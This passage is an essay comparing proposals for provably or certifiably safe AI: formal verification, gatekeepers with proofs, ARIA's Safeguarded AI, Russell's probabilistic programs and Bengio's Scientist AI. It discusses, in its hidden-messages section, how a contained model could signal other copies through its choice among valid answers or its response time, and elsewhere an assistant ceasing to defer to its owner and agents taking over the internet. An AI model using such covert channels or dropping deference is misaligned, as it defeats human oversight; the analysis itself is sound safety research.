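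Omohundro still held the stronger view when he commented on Ammann's post. He argued that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability, so any safety method that works against them must use formal proof. Recent events support his claim about vulnerabilities. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, writes that Anthropic's models reportedly found thousands of them, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a heavily audited operating system. But it doesn't follow that every defence needs a formal proof, since a computer with no network connection is safe from remote attack without one.

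### What verifiers can prove about networks

Engineers can sometimes prove a property of the network itself, before it produces any outputs. Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 10, two hidden units and one output *y*:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x-3) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 5-x) \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

They want to prove that *y* never exceeds 8. A verifier can first find the range of each unit separately. The first unit reaches at most 7 and the second at most 5, so *y* is at most 12, which is too high a bound to prove the claim. But the units can't both reach their maximum at once, because the first is highest when *x* is large and the second when *x* is small. The verifier therefore splits the inputs at 5. Between 0 and 5, the first unit reaches at most 2 and the second at most 5. Between 5 and 10, the first reaches at most 7 and the second stays at 0. In both halves *y* is at most 7,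 which completes the proof.

Each unit of this kind is either active or at zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed that a verifier can often avoid checking most of them. They used their program, Reluplex, to examine an experimental version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu that consisted of 45 networks. Each network handled one combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft are too close in height. It took the other five inputs and had 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters.

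One property was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found inputs on which some networks violated other properties. These proofs concern the networks' advice, and proving that the aircraft miss each other would also require a world model of how both fly.

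Verifiers have improved since then. Researchers compare them in a yearly competition, where a typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A program called α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2025. The competition's benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters.

VGG-16 is still more than 1,000 times smaller than the ChatGPT of 2023, and each ACAS Xu network is about 13 million times smaller. The properties checked in these networks are also much easier to state than anything people want from a chatbot. For example, "the label doesn't change when the pixels change slightly" can be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula for harmful advice.

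In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues against trying to verify large models. He calls their parameters "completely intractable to reason about", even in a model with only a few billion. He adds that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. That is too sweeping, since engineers can include the rounding in a proof, but in 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard did use rounding errors to fool networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

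Ammann largely agrees that the parameters of large models are intractable, and Omohundro doesn't expect existing verification methods to be practical for them. Interpretability research can shorten proofs about models, but so far only for very small ones. Both advocates instead rely on gatekeepers. In Omohundro's version, the AI system must supply a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification, so the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

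### Proofs about ordinary code

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of hand-written code, so people can rely on the checker without trusting or understanding the AI that wrote the proof. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the proof.

Finding the proofs used to be the difficulty. The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can access. Anthropic says verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, while Ammann says it took about 27 for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced that it had proved confidentiality for seL4 on 64-bit ARM processors. This means that, under a list of assumptions,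 a program running on the kernel can't learn information without authorisation. Proofcraft had proved more than two years earlier that the code meets its specification on those processors.

AI has made formal software verification much faster. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

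The comparison with seL4 makes the newer project look better than it is, because its proofs establish a narrower property. One of them shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The seL4 proofs cover all of the kernel's specified behavior. Still, ruling out memory errors removes one of the most common ways to break into a computer, and nobody would have spent 20 person-years verifying each of 123 libraries.

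A proof also does not show that the specification was right. Ammann describes how a team used general-purpose AI to port the compression program zlib to Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That property is important, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Users also want smaller files, and someone has to specify that separately.

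Proving that a model's code is correct does not prove how the model will behave, because its behaviour also depends on its trained parameters. If engineers verified every line of the program that runs the charity's AI agent, they would know that the computer carries out the network's calculation correctly. But if the trained parameters cause the agent to leak donor records when someone poses as a lawyer, it would still leak them.

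Verified code can still make the barriers around a model more reliable. The safety case for keeping a model's parameters inside a building depended on a limit on outgoing data. If software enforces such a limit, engineers can prove that it is correct whatever the model outputs. Between 2012 and 2017, HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, built verified flight-control software that expert attackers failed to break, including software for a manned helicopter.

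### Whether a model can cover the physical world

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had proved that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software from running.

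Ammann replies that a world model has to be sound, meaning that all its claims are true, but doesn't have to be exact. Engineers can base a proof on a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, as long as that vague claim is right. The tank's world model is of this kind, because it gives a range for demand instead of predicting it. Ammann adds that a monitor can detect readings that contradict the model and hand control to a cautious backup.

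Her reply works when a range can be wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. If the tank's engineers accept that the valve might stick open, no setting is provably safe and the gatekeeper has to reject everything, unless they add a relief valve. People are harder to model than valves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests describing human behaviour as a set of possible actions and requiring safety for every one of them. A self-driving car can hardly drive past a pavement if that set includes a pedestrian jumping in front of it at any moment, but if the set leaves this out, the proof doesn't cover cases where somebody jumps.

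In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound models can feasibly be made precise enough to be useful. He also argued that monitoring would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. The second argument is weak, because a proof that the tank is safe assumes that demand stays above 0.5 bar, and it makes sense to check that assumption by measuring demand. The first is a prediction about complicated systems, which can be tested by building a model of one and measuring how often the real system goes outside the model's bounds.

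Dickson expects AI to help with finding proofs but thinks the main difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. He argues that if overcoming those takes superintelligence, the help will come too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write models as they already help programmers write code. The results with Claude and zlib confirm that AI can help find proofs, as both expected, but are weaker evidence about modelling, because world models are easiest to write for software.

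### DNA screening

Both sides use machines that make DNA to order as an example, because these machines could help someone build a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds reads Tegmark and Omohundro as wanting the machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He says this would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't yet know what all human DNA does, and predicting a new molecule's effects would take quantum chemistry.

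Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed this. Instead, a biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it can't make anything else. Checking whether a sequence is on a list requires no biology, so such a proof is feasible, just as it is feasible to prove that nobody can log in without a password. The board would still have to answer the scientific question of which sequences are safe, and researchers would have to wait for its approval before making anything new.

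However, the critics were responding to a real proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a "bioengineering agent" that would use a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harm is below a set limit. This is very close to what Hatfield-Dodds describes.

Ammann defends a version of this more ambitious idea. She writes that we could show a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body, by taking each protein the virus makes and each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, that would be 30,000 pairs. This illustrates a sound but imprecise model, because it would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. But modelling even one pair reliably enough for a guarantee is hard,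 and the test covers only viruses, while bacteria can cause disease without entering cells. Ammann accepts that the wider system she has in mind is beyond current capabilities.

### Conversation and hidden messages

Ammann doesn't think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. The approach aims to contain an advanced model and still get useful answers from it, without trying to change the model's goals.

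Even a correct answer to a technical question could carry a dangerous hidden message. If a million delivery schedules meet the specification, a model's choice among them can convey about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A model could use many such choices to send a message to another copy of itself. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The model can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

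This would work for some mathematical problems, but few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer. Ammann suggests that engineers could instead limit how many bits the choice among acceptable answers conveys. A commenter on her post pointed out that a model's response time might also convey information. Another asked what fraction of economically valuable work such AI could do if it were limited to tasks with a provably unique answer. Nobody gave an estimate, but the fraction is probably small for programming, writing or management.

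### The argument from undecidability

A different objection is that no verifier can exist even in principle. Suppose a program could decide whether any other program would ever launch a missile. Given any harmless program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and launches a missile when P finishes. Checking the new program would then reveal whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can build a general procedure for containing a superintelligent program.

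The proof is correct, but it concerns a procedure that must give the right answer for every possible program. A gatekeeper can instead reject anything that comes without a valid proof, including many safe programs, just as the tank's verifier rejects some harmless settings. Verifying a neural network that takes inputs of limited size and runs for a fixed number of steps is decidable, because a computer could in principle try every input, but the difficulty is the amount of computation required. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying networks with units like those in ACAS Xu is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

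Undecidability therefore doesn't rule out guaranteed safe AI, but it means the gatekeeper will never approve some safe and useful systems. Nobody knows how much usefulness would be lost.

### What each side concedes

| Task | Advocates | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties of ordinary code | Feasible and urgent | Feasible and useful |
| Proving properties of a large model's parameters | Impractical | Impractical |
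| Guaranteeing that a chatbot does no harm | Not a suitable use | Impossible for now |
| Restricting a DNA machine to an approved list | Feasible | Not what they were criticising |
| Judging whether new DNA is safe | Ammann hopes for it eventually | Far beyond present science |
| Running power grids or supply chains | A good fit | Doubtful |

The two sides disagree less about particular tasks than their titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He acknowledges that these arguments often come from different people.

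His complaint applies to Russell's case too. The companies Russell criticises sell general-purpose models that talk to anyone about anything, and Ammann excludes that use. The approach would allow an opaque network to run a gas tank or write a program that comes with a proof, but it gives a developer no way to certify the same network as an open-ended assistant. A government that required this kind of guarantee would be asking companies to replace their general-purpose models with many narrower ones.

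Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together achieve a lot, particularly if they protected power grids and water supplies from attack. The dispute over these physical systems is about whether anyone can write a good enough world model, and a working example would help settle it. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposals "vaporware" in early 2025 and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the field was less than two years old and ARIA was already funding projects to test the idea.

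### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and started in 2024 under Dalrymple. It initially planned to show that a gatekeeper could let advanced AI do valuable work in a safety-critical industry with mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped the demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. Theorists would design languages for world models, specifications and proofs, a machine-learning team would get £18 million to build AI that could use them, and other teams would apply the results. In April 2025, University of Oxford (2025) reported that nine teams had started work on applications, including one that planned to calculate guarantees for AI that manages business processes.

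In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because general models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. As a first demonstration, he suggested a formally verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids and water systems depend.

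ARIA then also dropped the second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer alternative to general chat access, but the case for it became much weaker once companies offered dangerous capabilities to the public.

Ammann took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme moved the £18 million to software tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write models and proofs while people check the specifications. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, with goals ranging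 from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test their work.

The programme's results so far are mostly theory and preparation. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, and its *Funded projects* describes their intended output as a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. A team working on medicine supplies interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA's accounts of the programme don't report a gatekeeper that controls a real physical system with a quantified guarantee.

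ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers fail. But it leaves the disputed claim about grids and supply chains largely untested, and moves the money to software, where the critics already agreed that proofs are useful. A verified firewall could limit the damage a rogue agent does, but it wouldn't show that any agent is safe. Ammann still plans to extend the tools, as they mature, to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

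## Building AI from components whose meaning is known

A gatekeeper checks an opaque network's outputs without changing the network. Russell's own research instead aims to build general-purpose AI that people understand from the start, which he calls well-founded AI. In *Community Perspective*, a 2023 interview by Schmidt Sciences, which funds the work, he defines it as AI for which we can rigorously understand how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. Predicting what it will do is probably the hardest of these, as it is for the double pendulum.

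Russell works on this with two Berkeley colleagues, Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung. Their project combines probabilistic programming, a theory of how to build agents from components, and formal verification. Its core hypothesis is that general-purpose AI must have knowledge and reason with it. Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* illustrates this with LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves. Its inventors had to use their knowledge of physics because there were no earlier LIGOs to learn from.

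### A short probabilistic program

A probabilistic program describes how causes in the world produce data, including the part that chance plays. The computer then works backwards from the data to the likely causes. Suppose three stations, A, B and C, listen for earthquakes and underground explosions:

```
An event happens this minute:     probability 0.01
A station picks up an event:      probability 0.8
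A station has a false alarm:      probability 0.05
A station reports a signal if it picks up an event or has a false alarm.
```

Every line is about something real, and a seismologist can check every number against records. In one particular minute, A and B report a signal and C doesn't. If there was an event, each station had a probability of 1 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.81 of reporting a signal. If there wasn't, the probability was 0.05. The probability of an event is therefore

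$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.81^2 \times 0.19}{0.01 \times 0.81^2 \times 0.19 \;+\; 0.99 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.35$$

Before the signals it was 0.01.

An analyst later learns that there was an explosion and wants to know why the figure was so low. She can see that each signal multiplied the odds of an event by about 16 and that C's silence divided them by five. She finds that C was switched off for repairs. When she removes C from the program, the answer is 73%. Nothing else in the program changes, unlike when engineers retrain a network.

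The program also assumes that false alarms are independent. If one in ten of each station's false alarms comes from a storm that shakes A and B together, the correct answer is about 49%, not 73%. Someone who thinks of storms can easily fix this mistake, but nothing in the program shows that storms matter.

### Listening for nuclear tests

Russell and several colleagues built a much larger program of this kind, NET-VISA, to help enforce the treaty that bans nuclear tests. The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, has to work out what happened and where from the signals of about 150 seismic stations. *The Future of AI*, a set of Russell's lecture slides, gives the whole model in 14 statements. These describe an unknown number of events, each with a time, place, depth and magnitude, and how likely each station is to detect each event. In the model, one event in 1,000 is something other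 than an earthquake, and all such events happen at the surface. So if NET-VISA places an event 300 kilometres down, it has to classify it as an earthquake, and anyone can find the line that requires this.

NET-VISA does learn from data, using past records to estimate quantities such as each station's rate of false signals. Each of these quantities has a stated meaning, unlike a neural network's parameters.

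Working backwards is much harder than in the small example. If 20 signals could each come from any of three events or from noise, there are 4²⁰ possible explanations, or about a trillion. The computer has to search for a good one and may stop before it finds the best, so people can understand every line of the model and still get a wrong answer from it.

A Berkeley thesis, *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, reports that NET-VISA missed around 60% fewer events than the automatic system in use at the time. NET-VISA has run as an additional scanner since January 2018, according to Qorbani, Ali and colleagues (2022), who work at the CTBTO. Russell's slides overstate its role by calling it "the operational system" for the treaty. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) found that the scanner added about 4.6% to the number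 of events in a bulletin that human analysts produce. In June 2023, the CTBTO was still developing the software, according to *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023).

The 60% and the 4.6% are compatible, because analysts already found many of the events that the old software missed. Both figures are good evidence that a human-readable program can do useful work in a difficult job, but neither is a comparison with a neural network.

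### MIT's programs and neural networks

ProbComp's *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026) makes larger claims for probabilistic programming platforms from MIT. It says they have beaten machine learning in several fields since 2019, but gives no scores. Its most specific figure, that programs on these platforms need about 20 times fewer lines than experts' handwritten code, does not compare them with neural networks.

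In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a probabilistic program that learns handwritten characters. In one test, it was given one example of an unfamiliar character and had to pick out the same character from 20 drawn by someone else. The program was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% and 13.5% for the two best neural networks in the study. It did well largely because the researchers had built in the knowledge that people draw characters with pen strokes. Neural networks have improved a great deal since then.

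These domains are tiny compared with a general assistant's. NET-VISA represents little more than events, stations and signals. An assistant gets questions about contracts, jokes and broken marriages, and nobody knows how to define a broken promise as precisely as NET-VISA defines an event's depth. Success with earthquakes shows that the method works where people already have a good theory of the subject, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

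### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio keeps neural networks but changes what engineers train them to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with a dozen co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and would estimate how likely statements are to be true. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing it.

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05, the estimated probability that the statement is true. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next word, so they reflect what people tend to write as well as what is true.

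Engineers would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date, which is true even though the Earth is round. The network would then have to judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the Earth is flat. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which flat-Earth claims flood the internet. An ordinary model would learn to repeat them, while Scientist AI should learn only about the people who make them.

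A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help to answer a question. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes "there will be a storm". The main network, called the Predictor, puts the chance of a storm at 0.3, the chance of closure in a storm at 0.8 and the chance of closure otherwise at 0.1. The answer is then

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

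If the Predictor outputs 0.6 when queried about the bridge directly, at least one of the four numbers must be wrong. Training is meant to remove such contradictions. Much like the seismic program, the Predictor uses named causes with a probability for each, but its 0.8 comes from a neural network rather than from a source people can check, as in the seismic program.

Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the risk with a footballer who plays for Brazil and forecasts Brazil's results. He can make a forecast of defeat come true by playing badly. A Predictor that learned from the consequences of its forecasts might similarly learn to make them come true, so it would learn only from a fixed dataset.

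The same Predictor can act as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to serious harm, so the system withholds the answer. LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI to check the actions of other companies' agents and block the dangerous ones.

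### What the safety argument proves

The 2025 plan claims that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, which is the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from the training data D and some initial assumptions P₀:

$$P(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D)$$

Here x is the context of a question and y is the statement to judge. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach this ideal answer.

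Converging to the ideal answer is an advantage over training that rewards whatever people approve of, but the ideal answer can still be wrong. The seismic program calculated its 35% correctly, yet the figure was too low because C was switched off, and more computing power would not have corrected it.

A finished Predictor will also only approximate the ideal, and some approximations might be dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to limit the probability of getting one. They define a Predictor as dangerous if it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with its guardrail on. They imagine sorting all possible untrained networks into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply this share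 by. Then

$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor} \le C \times R$$

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either one, and that experiments could show that R is large but could not certify that it is small. Sampling untrained networks wouldn't help much, because almost none of them would be as accurate as a finished Predictor.

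Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, it requires a guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If 1% of networks make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a single flaw, such as underrating the harm of flattery, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of networks had that flaw, R would be at least about 1%. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but they give no figure for the case where mistakes aren't independent.

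### Whether Scientist AI is still a black box

Scientist AI changes how the network is trained but leaves it opaque. Bengio and colleagues concede that the Predictor could hold beliefs in its internal calculations that the Explainer's statements don't reveal. They expect that such beliefs could do serious harm only through a pattern of wrong answers, which training penalises. Their argument gives a reason to expect good behaviour, but people still couldn't interpret the network's internal calculations.

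The design gives the network's *outputs* a known meaning, which helps with assurance. Of 1,000 statements that the Predictor rates at 5%, about 50 should turn out to be true, and an outsider can count how many do. A chatbot's advice can't generally be checked this way. But counting won't establish that the Predictor is right about a catastrophe it rates at one in 100 million, because that would take the same impossible amount of testing as before.

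LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) limits the safety case to the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The last is a large gap. The 2025 plan describes how someone could turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting back what happened. A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the approach will have the same alignment failures as agents.

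By late 2026, LawZero had published theory and some experiments, but no Scientist AI. The July safety case specifies what rewriting the training data has to achieve but does not include a finished algorithm for it. In one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page, existing open language models detected noise that researchers had added to their activations. LawZero started with $40 million from donors, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million more, as LawZero (2026) announced. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

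### Whether understood parts make an understood whole

Russell's approach depends on the assumption that people who understand every component of a system also understand the system. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 gives reason to doubt this. Most likely, the legs jolted a sensor as they unfolded, and the software registered the jolt as touchdown and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software each worked as designed, but the mistake was in how they fitted together.

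A proof about one component usually relies on assumptions about the others. Russell's slides contain a good example, which concerns what an AI system wants. Suppose an assistant is considering a purchase that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10. If the assistant buys at once, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If the assistant asks first, and its owner approves only good purchases, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. An assistant that is uncertain about what its owner wants therefore has a reason to let her overrule it or switch it off. Russell presents this as a theorem, and it explains a machine's aims much more clearly than anyone can explain a chatbot's.

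But the owner is a component too. If she misjudges purchases with probability *e*, asking is worth

$$6(1-e) - 4e = 6 - 10e$$

which is less than 2 once she is wrong more than 40% of the time. An assistant that calculated this correctly would stop asking. She might well be wrong that often about a plan too complicated for her to follow. Russell lists imperfect humans as a subject of continuing research.

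Many decisions that are each acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable risk. Scientist AI's guardrail withholds an answer if it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount. Suppose the limit is 2%, and 500 answers each pass because they raise the odds by only 1%. If their effects multiply, together they raise the odds by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and say that anyone who deploys the system must show how the risks of separate answers combine. They suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, which would help if the Predictor's estimates are right.

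Russell's project aims to develop a theory of when the good properties of an agent's components carry over to the whole agent, but there is little sign of it yet. Schmidt Sciences lists five papers from the project, dated 2023 and 2024. One is about probabilistic programs and another is the study of look-ahead in Leela's chess network, but none presents a general-purpose agent. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that core ideas existed for consistent world models, cumulative learning and long-term planning, but that they did not form "an integrated whole".

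### Programs too large to read

A general assistant would need far more than 14 statements. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, had about 25 million rules and facts by 2017. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 35 working years to read them all. Reading them separately also wouldn't reveal how they interact, and they form about 300 trillion pairs.

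Nobody would write such a program by hand today. ProbComp expects AI engineers to write part of the code and computers to learn other parts from data or generate them from ordinary language. People could then lose track of what the program contains, much as they have with neural networks.

A huge readable program would still be easier to repair after a failure than a network. If it gave a wrong answer, engineers could list the few statements that led to it and correct the false one, as the analyst did with station C. But a safety case has to show *beforehand* that no harmful combination exists, and tracing one failure doesn't show that.

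The names in a learned program may also be wrong. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues who named a routine something like UNDERSTAND and then assumed that it understood. He suggested renaming it G0034 to see whether anyone was still convinced. In NET-VISA, the variable "depth" represents depth because the model uses it to predict when seismic waves will arrive, and stations measure when they do. But a computer-generated variable called "user is in danger" might respond to capital letters and swearing. Engineers would have to test what it responds to, as interpretability researchers do with neurons.

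### AlphaGo and other hybrids

Neural networks will most likely remain in perception, because nobody can write rules for recognising a cat. A practical well-founded system might therefore resemble AlphaGo, which combines search with trained networks. Engineers can prove some useful properties of AlphaGo without understanding its networks, such as that it never plays an illegal move, but they can't prove that it plays well, because the search relies on the networks' evaluations to choose moves.

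Search can make a bad evaluation more harmful. Suppose a network wrongly rates one position in 100 as almost certainly won. A program that compares 300 positions has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these, and will play towards it because it has the best rating. Searching further ahead often exposes the error, since positions near the end of a game are easier to judge. But KataGo, which has the same kind of design, still lost most of its games to the ring attack even when it searched very deeply. Understanding how the search worked didn't help anyone foresee the defeat.

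A better way to include a network is to treat it as an unreliable instrument, as the seismic program does with its stations. One line of the program would give the network's error rate, and the program would weigh the network's output against other evidence. This limits the damage as long as the stated rate is roughly right for the inputs the system receives. An error rate measured in KataGo's ordinary games would have been far too low against an opponent trained to produce positions that KataGo misjudged.

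## The objection that safer designs could not compete

Many people who share Russell's worries doubt that companies will switch to AI they can certify. Such designs may never match the abilities of deep learning, or may match them too late to matter. Rivals may also overtake any developer or country that waits for certifiable AI. Any of these problems could arise without the others.

None of these points is evidence that today's systems are safe enough. Uncertified aircraft would crash just as often even if no airline could make money with certified ones. The objection is relevant to whether anyone will meet Russell's demand, and how much it would cost to do so.

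### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reason to doubt that readable designs can keep up. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he described a pattern he saw over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress stalls. Eventually, a more general method that can use far more computing power overtakes the program. He recommended two such methods, search and learning.

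Chess was one of his examples. Many researchers tried to program computers with strong players' understanding of a position, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching huge numbers of moves. In speech recognition, programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods, which later lost to deep learning.

Developments since 2019 have mostly supported his view. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He described similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. These models learned to program without anyone writing down the rules for them. Cyc, with its millions of handwritten facts, never became a general assistant, and NET-VISA does well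 in a narrow field that seismologists already understood.

The lesson doesn't rule out AI that people can certify. Engineers understand how search works, and both search and probabilistic programs give better results with more computing power. Sutton's argument is strongest against knowledge that people write in by hand. Russell's colleagues could let computers learn that knowledge instead, though this would make the program harder to certify.

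In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models were a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. If he is right, their successors will keep learning while in use and may be even harder to certify. Aviation's draft standard for machine learning covers only models that engineers freeze after training.

### Russell's doubts about scaling

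Russell has long doubted that making language models larger would be enough to produce general AI. In his 2023 testimony, he cited ChatGPT's invented facts and contradictory answers to simple questions as signs that it wasn't using a coherent internal model of the world. He conceded that this evidence was anecdotal. In February 2026, according to Stellar Moments, he told a podcast that general AI was still several major breakthroughs away. He called the present paradigm "fundamentally impoverished" and said that scaling had only hidden its limits.

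By late 2026, models were doing much that his doubts suggested they would fail at, such as planning and carrying out long software projects and writing machine-checked proofs. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI.

This doesn't quite refute Russell, because besides scaling up next-word prediction, companies used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and gave them tools. But these are general methods of the kind Sutton recommended, and the networks are still opaque.

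Deep learning has kept improving since 2023, when one could still argue that it would soon stop and that abandoning it would therefore sacrifice little. That argument is now very weak. The case for an alternative has to rest on safety, and anyone who switches now gives up far more than they would have in 2023. But more capable models can also do more harm, so the same progress makes safety more important.

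### Whether alternatives would arrive in time

Neither LawZero nor Russell's project has a finished system yet. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents could take over the entire internet. If he is even roughly right, a design that needs ten years to mature will not be ready during some of the most dangerous years.

How late it would be depends partly on how fast everyone else is moving. Suppose a safer design is a tenth as capable as the best opaque models, by some measure. It triples in capability each year, while the opaque models double. It catches up after

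$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln (3/2)} \approx 5.7\ \text{years}$$

If the opaque models improved by only 50% a year, the safer design would catch up in 3.3 years, and if they stopped improving, it would catch up in 2.1. If both kinds improved at the same rate, the safer design would never catch up. These rates are invented, but they show why someone who wants a different kind of AI might support a slowdown, even if it makes no existing model safe.

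AI that writes proofs could also shorten the delay by reducing the work that proofs require. But it helps engineers less with deciding what to prove, and it also speeds up work on opaque models.

### How much work a verified system could do

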